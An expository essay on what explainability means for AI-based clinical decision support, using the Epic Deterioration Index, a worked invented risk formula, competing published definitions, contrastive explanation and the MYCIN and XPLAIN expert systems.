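# Explainability in AI-based clinical decision support: what an explanation must let a person reconstruct

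## Clinical decision support systems and their predictions

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician information, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Examples include a prescribing program that warns a doctor about two drugs that interact badly and a ward screen that ranks patients by their risk of getting worse. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) defines CDSSs broadly enough to include software that fetches a relevant document at the right moment, or that lays out a patient's data so that a problem is easier to spot.

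*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based clinical decision support back to the 1970s. The early systems were slow, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were often confined to universities. People were already asking who would be at fault if a doctor followed advice that the system could not fully explain. This was an early form of the debate about explainability, the property that lets a person reconstruct why a system produced a given prediction.

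Many of these systems now run inside the electronic health record, the database where a hospital keeps each patient's measurements, diagnoses and notes. ASTP, the US health department's technology office, defines predictive AI as software that uses statistics or machine learning to classify patients or give each one a risk score. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic health records (ASTP, 2025). Language models, which give advice in sentences, can also serve as decision support.

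### Stored rules and trained models

Older systems use IF-THEN rules written by medical experts. The software checks the patient's data against each rule, and when the IF part holds, it shows the clinician the THEN part. Point scores are similar. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, a score that a nurse can calculate from a patient's vital signs, to watch for deterioration. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that the designers of NEWS2 chose the signs using expert opinion and clinical experience, and left out age, frailty and laboratory results.

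To build a trained model, developers choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect the records of many past patients, including what happened to each one. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the calculation's outputs are close to the known outcomes, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, built such a model at the University of Michigan to predict deterioration on general wards. They trained it on 105,457 hospital stays, used another 26,089 to tune its settings, and held back 33,472 from the following year to test it on patients not used in training.

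If someone asks for the reason behind a rule, its author can point to the trial or guideline it came from. A weight, however, is set to fit the records. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that any justification for a weight must therefore lead back to choices people made during development, such as which patients to include and which errors to tolerate.

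### From the record to a decision

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the full process by which a prediction reached the bedside as an alert at Stanford Hospital. The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a trained model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software.

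Every 15 minutes the software takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's record and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the patient will die in hospital, suffer a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care or need the rapid response team, the staff on call for emergencies on the wards. If the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician both receive an alert. The alert instructs them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. It doesn't require any particular treatment, and they may decide that the patient is fine.

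The score is easy to misread as a percentage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied another Epic model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That model predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) on the same 0-to-100 scale, and they warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their data, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under one common definition of sepsis was 9.

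People, not the model, choose the threshold, and they trade one kind of error for another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the Deterioration Index at two thresholds from one earlier study. At 41, its sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) was 50%, and its positive predictive value (the share of flags that prove right) was 6%. At 54, sensitivity fell to 24% and positive predictive value rose to 14%. A low threshold also risks what Sutton and colleagues call alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unimportant warnings start to dismiss all of them.

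Gallo and colleagues evaluated the Stanford alert by comparing patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with patients just above it, because the two groups should be much alike except for the alert. For patients at the threshold, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergency calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests taken together, though the uncertainty was wide (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points). There was no clear change in deaths. The result reflects the score, the alert and the bedside meeting together, so it doesn't isolate the score's contribution.

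### An invented example

The following invented model is small enough to work through by hand. It estimates the risk that a ward patient will need transfer to intensive care. It has three inputs, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the patient is breathing fast, whether the patient's blood lactate is high (lactate is a substance that can build up when tissues run short of oxygen), and whether the patient is 75 or over.

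log-odds = −3 + 1.0 × (fast breathing) + 1.5 × (high lactate) + 0.5 × (age 75 or over)

The log-odds of an event is the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 0 means an even chance, a negative number means less than 50% and a positive number means more. To turn log-odds back into a risk, one computes 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Three yes/no inputs allow only eight kinds of patient:

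| Fast breathing | High lactate | 75 or over | Log-odds | Risk of transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | −3.0 | 5% |
| no | no | yes | −2.5 | 8% |
| yes | no | no | −2.0 | 12% |
| yes | no | yes | −1.5 | 18% |
| no | yes | no | −1.5 | 18% |
| no | yes | yes | −1.0 | 27% |
| yes | yes | no | −0.5 | 38% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0 | 50% |

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentages. Being 75 or over always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which raises the risk from 5% to 8% for a patient with neither of the other signs and from 38% to 50% for a patient with both.

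Statisticians call this form of model logistic regression. The Deterioration Index is a more elaborate version, with 31 measures instead of three. The weights in this example are made up, but the inputs are fairly realistic. Cummings and colleagues included breathing rate, lactate and age in their Michigan model.

### Why a neural network is a black box

Anyone with the formula and a calculator can follow how the invented model calculates risk from a patient's data. They can't follow a neural network's prediction this way. The network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the prediction.

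Suppose a developer replaced the invented formula with a network that had the same three inputs, two layers of a hundred units each and a single output. It would have 300 weights between the inputs and the first layer, 10,000 between the two layers and 100 at the end, or 10,400 in all. No single weight would capture the effect of lactate, which would run through all the layers and could change with the patient's age and breathing. Real networks sometimes have millions of weights (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*). Even if a hospital had the full list, its staff might be unable to trace a prediction through it.

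A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and to one that a company keeps secret.

Epic's Deterioration Index was hard to inspect because it was secret, not because it was especially complex. It uses logistic regression, a form that people can read, but Cummings and colleagues reported in 2021 that Epic had not publicly shared the index's structure, its parameters or how the company trained it. Outside researchers could therefore inspect it no better than a neural network. Publishing these details would solve the problem for the index but would do little for a neural network, which remains a black box even when all its weights are public.

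Secrecy also depends on the reader. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic makes full details of how it developed its newer sepsis model available to its customers, so a hospital's analysts may be able to read details that a patient cannot. Some readers also lack the training to use the information they receive. Even the three-input formula is opaque to someone who doesn't know what a logarithm is. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in algorithms, treats this technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity, alongside secrecy and the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning.

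### The whole model or one patient

A global explanation describes how a model works in general, while a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. A clinical researcher might want a global explanation to learn which variables matter most to the model's predictions, and a local one to learn why a specific patient received a particular prediction (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026).

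The answers can differ. In the invented model, high lactate has the largest weight, so a global account would list it first. But for an 80-year-old patient who is breathing fast and has normal lactate, the log-odds are −3 + 1.0 + 0.5 = −1.5, a risk of 18%, and lactate adds nothing. A doctor who knew only the global account might look for a lactate problem that the patient does not have.

Amann and colleagues compare this with laboratory testing. Doctors know in general which chemical reactions produce a blood result, and they use the tests even though they can't explain any individual result. Amann and colleagues conclude that a global explanation may be enough for some low-risk uses of a CDSS, while others will also need a local one.

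### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Developers are the first to need an explanation, because they must decide whether a model is fit to leave the laboratory. Amann and colleagues describe a model at Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from low-risk patients very well using X-ray images, but did badly elsewhere. It had picked up traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. An explanation of which parts of the images drove the predictions could have exposed the error before anyone tested the model on another hospital's patients. Developers can use technical and complicated explanations that would be useless on a ward.

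A regulator decides whether a company may sell the system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must first decide whether a program is a medical device, because a 2016 law removed some decision support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance. Where a product does need approval, a global explanation can raise questions that a performance figure hides. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, and found that they were correct almost equally often, 86.5% and 87.1% of the time. A method that scores the importance of each input showed that one network gave considerable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none. This doesn't prove that either network is biased, as McDermid and colleagues note, but a regulator would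 want to know about it.

The hospital has to decide whether to use the system, on which wards, and at what threshold. It can't safely rely on the supplier's figures, because Patel and colleagues found that three of Epic's models separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well in outside studies than the company had reported. According to ASTP, most US hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer check all or most of their models.

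Clinicians face a narrower decision, what to do about this patient now, and have less time to make it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system under development for coordinators of an intensive care unit, who must choose which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. A neural network predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, and the coordinator makes the choice. The dangerous error is a short predicted stay for someone who is still very ill. The developers therefore add a local explanation, a coloured chart of the five measures that most affected the prediction over the preceding hours, and hope that a doctor will notice when a prediction looks wrong. But in workshops that *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports, clinicians cared more about the data and clinical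 thinking behind a system than about how it worked, while regulators wanted to see how it performed and for which groups of patients it did worse.

Patients seldom use the software themselves, but its results affect them, and they may have to decide whether to accept a treatment or contest a decision. For these choices, patients and staff want more than an explanation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) asked a panel at a European university hospital, made up mostly of staff with a few patient representatives, to rank different kinds of transparency. The right to have a human review an automated decision came first, with 84% rating it essential. An account of the factors that determined the decision was rated essential by 68%.

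A court is usually the last to need an explanation, often long after the event, when it must decide whether anyone is liable for harm. McDermid and colleagues observe that it may need both a local explanation of the disputed prediction and a global one, for instance to see whether the model erred systematically against one group. By then the model may have changed. Hummel and colleagues, for example, retrain theirs as new data come in. Unless the hospital or the supplier has kept the old version and the patient's data as they stood that day, it may be impossible to reconstruct the prediction.

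## Explainability as the ability to reconstruct why a prediction was made

The idea that explainability is about reconstruction comes from Amann and colleagues, who in 2020 described explainability as a characteristic of a system "allowing a person to reconstruct why a certain AI came up with the presented ...". They warned that the field has no settled terminology. They offered their description as the essence of the idea, not as a precise test, and nearly every part of it leaves something undecided.

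### What the definition leaves open

A model can be explainable, in the sense that someone could explain it, even if nobody has done so (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025, *Explanation Beyond Intuition*). It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), a software engineering paper, allows one system to explain another, as when a phone app explains what a coffee machine is doing. Similarly, in some clinical tools a neural network makes the prediction and a second program produces the reasons. If the supplier removes the second program, the network is unchanged, but its users no longer have an explanation.

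"A person" could be a developer, a nurse or a patient. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, criticises existing definitions for using words as generic as "user" and "human". Amann and colleagues expect developers to cope with more complex methods than "technologically unsavvy" doctors and patients, and they note that physicians rarely have time to analyse why they disagree with a system. But the definition includes none of these distinctions, so a system could qualify as explainable because one engineer could work out the reasons for its predictions in a week. Leue and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring anyone who uses their definition to specify what needs explaining, to a typical member of which group, in what context and for what goal.

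"Reconstruct" is a stronger word than "understand", because people can only reconstruct something that really happened. A doctor who arrives at a convincing but false account of why the model made a prediction hasn't reconstructed anything. How complete a true account must be is a separate question. Leue and colleagues compare an earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues, in which an explanation has to make the reader understand, with one by Chazette, in which it only has to contribute to understanding. They choose the weaker definition, under which naming two relevant inputs out of 31 might be enough.

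"Why" can ask for a calculation, a comparison, a justification or a cause, and the definition doesn't choose between them.

"The presented predictions" are the ones that users see. At Stanford, the ward team gets an alert when a patient's deterioration score reaches 65. The patient's data and the model's weights explain the score, but a full explanation of the alert must also include the threshold, which people chose. A patient whose score stays at 60 triggers no alert, so the staff may never see a prediction. If that patient then collapses, the family may well want to know why the system sent no alert.

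### Rerunning a model without knowing why

Suppose an analyst has all 10,400 weights of the invented neural network, which takes the same three inputs as the invented formula: fast breathing, high lactate and age 75 or over. For an 80-year-old patient with fast breathing and high lactate, the network predicts a 50% risk of transfer to intensive care. The analyst can rerun the calculation, check every multiplication and get 50% each time, but if a doctor asks why the network predicted that risk, she can only show the arithmetic.

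The formula also gives this patient 50%, but it would let her tell the doctor that lactate contributed most and that the risk would have been 18% with normal lactate.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that, strictly speaking, a program's inner workings can always be described completely. But the description may be too unwieldy for any human to understand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, borrow Anders Søgaard's term "inference opacity" for this situation, in which even experts who inspect a model can't say why a given input produces a given output.

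The analyst can still run the network on all eight possible kinds of patient and record the results. She would then know exactly how its output depends on its inputs, without interpreting any of its weights. If the network's eight risks matched the formula's, she could give the doctor the same answer about lactate.

This doesn't work for larger models. With 31 yes/no inputs there would be more than two billion (2³¹) kinds of patient, and real measurements such as blood pressure take many more than two values. She would have to try a sample of inputs and look for a pattern. Merry and colleagues accept this kind of testing as evidence, but they warn that the model may not follow the pattern on unusual inputs.

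Her table, unlike the weights, is much shorter than the calculation, and a person can use it to work out what the model would do with a different patient. *Is accuracy enough?* (2026), a paper on decision support in clinical neurophysiology, defines an explainable system as one that explains its rationale and also gives users an idea of how it will behave in future.

### Plausible reasons unrelated to the computation

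Suppose a system prints "high lactate, fast breathing" beside every risk above 40%. The words come from a stock list and have nothing to do with what the network computed. They will often look right, because many very ill patients have both signs.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that a second program adds to a black box, but they cite two findings that make this example more plausible. Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanation methods produce reassuring results even for untrained models. Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which contain no information about the recommendation, can lead users to report about as much trust as genuine ones.

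The stock list fails the 2020 definition because a reader can't use it to reconstruct anything about the network. Other definitions are more lenient. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (2026) defines explainability as the extent to which a system can provide human-understandable reasons for its outputs, and doesn't require them to be the reasons the model used. In a March 2025 draft specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguish a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a "justification", which is enough to support the decision whatever actually affected it. An explanation can express either one. If the patient's lactate is high enough to support the prediction, the printed line might pass as a justification.

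Hatherley and colleagues observe that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. One could argue that AI explanations deserve the same leniency. But in one of the paper's own examples, a manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is a good reason to reject a proposal, but this manager will still say no if the money turns up. Similarly, a doctor who reads that high lactate is behind a prediction will expect the predicted risk to fall when the lactate does, but it won't if the network was responding to something else.

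Reasons can also mislead by omission. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn in *To explain or not to explain?* that an explanation can reflect a model accurately and still leave things out, which vendors could exploit to make a system look fair. Suppose the invented formula made the prediction for the 80-year-old, and the screen listed only breathing and lactate as reasons. Both reasons would be true, but a reader who worked from them would arrive at 38% instead of 50% and would not learn that the patient's age counted.

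### True reasons that the clinician cannot follow

The system could instead print the full calculation, which starts at −3.0 and adds 1.0 for breathing, 1.5 for lactate and 0.5 for age, giving total log-odds of 0.0. A statistician would understand this quickly, but a nurse unfamiliar with log-odds might read the 1.5 as one and a half percentage points, or the total of 0.0 as no risk.

Read literally, the 2020 definition covers this system, because "a person" can reconstruct the prediction. Blackman and Veerapen use a stricter definition, whose wording Hatherley and colleagues trace to Joseph Wadden. Under it, a system lacks explainability whenever the patient, or those involved in the patient's care, cannot currently understand the reasons for its decision because the system itself is not understandable to them. A statistician in another building who can reconstruct the prediction doesn't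 count unless that person has some part in the patient's care.

This is closer to what matters on a ward, but it oddly makes explainability depend on who is present. If the statistician joins the ward round only on Mondays, the same software could be explainable that day and a black box for the rest of the week. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the patient has to understand the reasons too, or only the doctor.

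Merry and colleagues suggest separating the claim from the evidence for it. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, while a pharmacologist checks the trials behind it. Here the claim could be "with normal lactate, this patient's predicted risk would be 18% instead of 50%". The nurse can use that sentence without knowing logarithms, and the statistician can check it against the formula.

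### True reasons for a wrong prediction

A predicted risk of 50% may be sound even if the patient never needs intensive care, since about half of such patients shouldn't need it. The estimate is more clearly wrong if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, so that the high lactate was someone else's and the 80-year-old's own lactate is normal. With the correct value, the formula would have given 18%. The explanation is still true, because the formula gave 50% due to the high lactate value it received, and the doctor may understand this fully.

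Merry and colleagues accept this consequence and write that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". Their framework requires evidence that an explanation describes the model, and treats whether the model describes the world as a separate question. This seems right, because if only correct predictions could have explanations, nobody could explain a mistake, and mistakes are often what developers and courts most need to understand.

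*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, similarly separates whether a highlighted part of an image influenced the prediction from whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. If a model relies on the edges of the slide, an explanation that highlights them is true of the model but makes no medical sense. A pathologist who sees it has good reason to distrust the prediction.

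Amann and colleagues expect explanations to expose mainly systematic errors, such as those a model makes because its training data left out certain patients. They think random errors, for instance from faulty records, are much harder to catch and will probably go unnoticed when the doctor and the system agree. The swapped blood sample is a random error. The explanation shows the doctor that the prediction depends heavily on lactate, which is useful if she already doubts the sample, but it doesn't show that the lactate value is wrong.

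To reconstruct why a prediction was made, a particular reader must therefore be able to reach, in the time available, an account that is true of the model and good enough to work out how the prediction would have changed with different inputs. Being able to repeat the calculation is not enough. Merry and colleagues similarly define a model as explainable if there is an explanation that represents it accurately, uses language its audience understands, and serves its purpose.

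### Two levels, and the comparison with laboratory tests

Amann and colleagues divide explainability into two levels, which correspond to global and local explanations. A global explanation ranks a trained model's inputs by importance. A local explanation identifies the inputs that mattered for one patient, so that clinicians can check for signs of a false prediction, such as patient data that look unlike the model's training data.

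They compare the ranking to a doctor's general knowledge of the chemistry behind a blood test. The second level has no counterpart in laboratory tests, but they expect it to be regularly available for AI-based CDSSs.

The comparison slightly overstates what a ranking explains. The chemistry of a lactate test explains why more lactate in the blood gives a higher reading. A ranking shows that lactate matters most to the model, but not how the model uses it. Merry and colleagues make this objection to feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. They count such scores only as possible evidence for an explanation. They also require an account of how the parts combine. For example, someone may know that a model derives one risk factor from age and another from blood pressure without knowing whether it adds or multiplies them.

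The objection applies to the second level too. For the 80-year-old, the correct ranking is lactate, then breathing, then age. A doctor who had only this ranking couldn't tell whether normal lactate would have reduced the risk from 50% to 45% or to 18%. A system could therefore provide both levels without letting anyone reconstruct the prediction in the fuller sense. As Merry and colleagues acknowledge, rankings can still reveal that a model depends on something it shouldn't.

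### How later definitions compare

Julia Amann and Vince Madai, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in 2022 with a larger group and a case study of an emergency-call system. Amann, Vetter and colleagues define explainability in general as additional information, next to the system's performance, on how it arrives at a certain output. Unlike the earlier definition, theirs refers to "how" instead of "why" and does not mention a person. It is easier to check whether a supplier has provided information than whether somebody can reconstruct something, but a printout of 10,400 weights would arguably meet their definition. They note separately that what makes a good explanation depends on who will use it and for what. Their definition also excludes a statement that the system was right for 87% of past patients, because that describes its performance. The earlier definition left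 this point open.

The recent definition closest to the 2020 wording is in the final version of the international specification, published in September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. "Given" means that somebody has to name the audience. "Behaviour" is broader than "presented predictions" because in the March draft it includes patterns across many decisions, so a consistent failure to flag one group of patients would count.

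Innani and colleagues define explainability as faithful, context-appropriate evidence that accompanies the output. They evaluate an explanation partly by its faithfulness to the model but don't assume that it reveals the model's true internal reasoning. One of their examples is a well-calibrated probability shown next to a cancer grade. The probability helps a pathologist decide how far to rely on the grade, but it contains no reason for the grade, so it would not be an explanation under the 2020 definition.

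Other definitions differ on who has to do the explaining. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) treats explainability as a system's active ability to generate reasons or evidence for its outputs. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the word more broadly, calling a system explainable if it offers some insight into how it reached an output or some justification for it. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, defines explainability as the degree to which a device's logic can be explained in a way that a person can understand.

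| Definition | What it requires | Who must understand | Must the reasons be the model's own? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amann and colleagues, 2020 | ability to reconstruct why | a person | yes, if "reconstruct" is taken seriously |
| Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022 | information on how an output arises | not specified | not specified |
| Wadden, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen | understandable reasons for the decision | the patient or those involved in care | implied |
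| Merry and colleagues | a representation of the model that serves a purpose | a stated audience | yes |
| ISO/IEC | comprehension of the reasons for behaviour | a given audience | not always, according to the draft |
| Innani and colleagues | evidence alongside the output | depends on the context | faithful, but not assumed to show the true reasoning |

Many writers don't draw these distinctions. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, 29 of which discussed transparency, explainability or a related concept, and found that these papers did not clearly separate the terms. A hospital that asks a supplier only for an "explainable" system could therefore receive a list of weights, a page of plausible justifications or a probability, and the supplier could cite a published definition to support any of them.

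## What a "why" question can ask: computation, contrast, justification or cause

The 80-year-old patient from the earlier examples is breathing fast and has high lactate, and the invented formula puts the risk of transfer to intensive care at 50%. A doctor who asks why could want any of four answers.

She may be asking about the computation, the steps from the inputs to 50%. In this case, those steps are the formula's additions, which raise the log-odds from −3.0 to 0.0.

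She may have expected a lower figure and want a contrast that explains why the risk is 50% rather than 18%, the risk for the same patient with normal lactate. The difference comes from the 1.5 for high lactate, which multiplies the odds of transfer by about 4.5.

She may doubt the formula and want a justification, which would be a reason to believe that high lactate goes with transfer to intensive care and that the link is this strong. The formula has no justification because its weights are invented, but the answers about computation and contrast are still complete and correct. The developers of a real model could cite the records they trained it on, its results on later patients, and medical knowledge about lactate.

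Or she may be asking what is causing the patient to get worse and what would help. Severe infection, heavy bleeding and a failing heart can each raise lactate. They need different treatments, but the formula gives 50% in all three cases. The outcome it predicts, transfer to intensive care, is also a staff decision rather than a change in the patient's body. If a hospital transferred every patient with high lactate, lactate would predict transfer very well in its records, whether or not the transfers helped patients.

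*A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) makes a coarser distinction between explaining how a system reached its result and explaining how the data relate to that result. On its account, the relation can be either an association or a cause, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which.

People can move between these questions without noticing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an animal a spider and not a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs while a beetle has six. The user then asks what supports the claim that spiders have eight legs. The program gives a purely statistical justification, which is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". When the user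 objects that an octopus also has eight legs, the program answers that it only classifies arthropods, a fact about its design that nobody could learn from the picture.

### Contrasts and the choice of a cause

By a definition from Halpern and Pearl that Miller recommends to AI researchers, each of the patient's three inputs caused the 50%. Informally, a set of conditions caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had the conditions been different, and the set includes nothing irrelevant. Normal lactate would have lowered the 50% to 18%, normal breathing to 27% and a younger age to 38%, so each input meets the definition.

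People who ask why something happened rarely want a full list of its causes. Miller finds that they pick out one or two, and that their choice depends on what they are comparing the event with. Someone who asks why P happened usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected instead. Miller calls Q the foil.

In *Making a Difference*, a philosophical paper on explanation, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because the drought may explain why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why it happened in India and not in other countries.

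Lipton argues that to explain a contrast, we must cite a cause that made the difference. Suppose that Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis too. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker test, under which a cause explains the contrast if it would not also have caused the alternative, here paresis in Jones. Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it would pass even if both men had syphilis.

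The same reasoning applies on a ward. Suppose the patient in the next bed is 60 and also has fast breathing and high lactate, which gives a risk of 38%. If a nurse asks why the 80-year-old's risk is higher, the answer is age, the input with the smallest weight. Lactate has the largest weight, but it doesn't explain the difference because it is high in both patients.

A system that chooses the foil itself may therefore answer a question the doctor didn't ask. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning. A doctor who expected 38% because she overlooked the patient's age needs to hear about age, while one who expected 10% because the patient looked comfortable needs to hear that the formula doesn't include how patients look.

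The same paper distinguishes contrastive explanations, which account for the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which show how small changes to the inputs could lead to a different outcome. The two overlap when only two outcomes are possible. They also overlap in the lactate example, where the counterfactual "normal lactate would have given 18%" answers the contrastive question "why 50% and not 18%?"

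Contrasts are often easier to explain than whole events. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites Lipton's point that explaining a contrast requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not finding every cause. So rerunning the neural network with normal lactate is enough to answer "why 50% and not 18%?"

A contrast is harder to explain when the cases differ in several ways, a problem that Lipton leaves open. The 80-year-old, for example, can be compared with a patient who has none of the three signs and a risk of 5%. Adding high lactate first raises the risk from 5% to 18%, while adding it last raises the risk from 18% to 50%. Lactate's share of the gap, in percentage points, therefore depends on the order in which the signs are added.

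Lipton also observes that the comparison with Jones is usually a substitute for what people really want to know, which is how things would have been different for Smith if he had not had paresis. Nobody can observe that. An analyst can come much closer with a model by changing only the lactate entry from "high" to "normal" and running the calculation again. But the resulting 18% is only what the formula would output. It doesn't show what would happen to the patient if the lactate fell, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without that change.

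### MYCIN and the missing justifications

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, could already give a very good account of its own computation. It used IF-THEN rules and prompted the doctor for facts as it needed them. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands, WHY and HOW, that the doctor could type in reply.

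In one session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, Rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN will conclude under this rule that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes one level up and explains that it needs the family to identify the organism using Rule 003.

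HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027. When she asks how it established the result of the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

In this way, a doctor could trace a conclusion back to her own answers. But MYCIN treated WHY as a question about the program, and answered with the rule that needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. If she wanted to know why an infection from outside the hospital points to this family of bacteria, she would get the same printout.

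*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how this became a problem when Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this reason and could apply the rule without it. A doctor needs the reason to judge whether an infection is dangerous enough to justify staining a child's teeth.

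Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed, or gave slow and tentative reasons, so the experts who wrote the rules had not simply been careless. The steps between the child's age and the advice are the same in every case, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

Some of what the rules omitted was non-medical. The order in which MYCIN tried its rules, and so asked many of its questions, depended on when somebody had entered each rule into the system. Even the certainty numbers were hard to justify, because in rules about causes they mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider.

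Clancey then wrote a program that restated 40 of the rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to fill in the remaining steps. Any such explanation has to stop somewhere, and Clancey notes that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into the theory of chemical bonds.

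A convincing justification can also be false. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited this explanation, but the sign remained useful. Ten years after his original article, Clancey (1993) took a more modest view of justifications in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He wrote that they don't prove a rule correct, but help later readers understand why someone wrote it and how to improve it.

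### XPLAIN and the reasons for digitalis advice

A similar problem arose with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked their questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a dose. Others asked why its advice was sensible, for instance why it recommended a temporary reduction. A few questions were about the program's wording. One user couldn't tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

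The program could answer only the questions about calculation. If a user asked why it was requesting the patient's calcium level, it printed that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check for sensitivities, and that it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium. It could also translate its code into English, and the translation showed that a calcium level above 10 led to a reduction factor of 0.75.

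The program could not give the medical reason. High calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, so together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmers used this knowledge to write the code, but the program did not need it to run. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

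Swartout built XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advice program and kept a record of how it had done so. He rejected the simplest remedy, storing a prepared explanation beside each step, because someone could change the code and forget to change the text.

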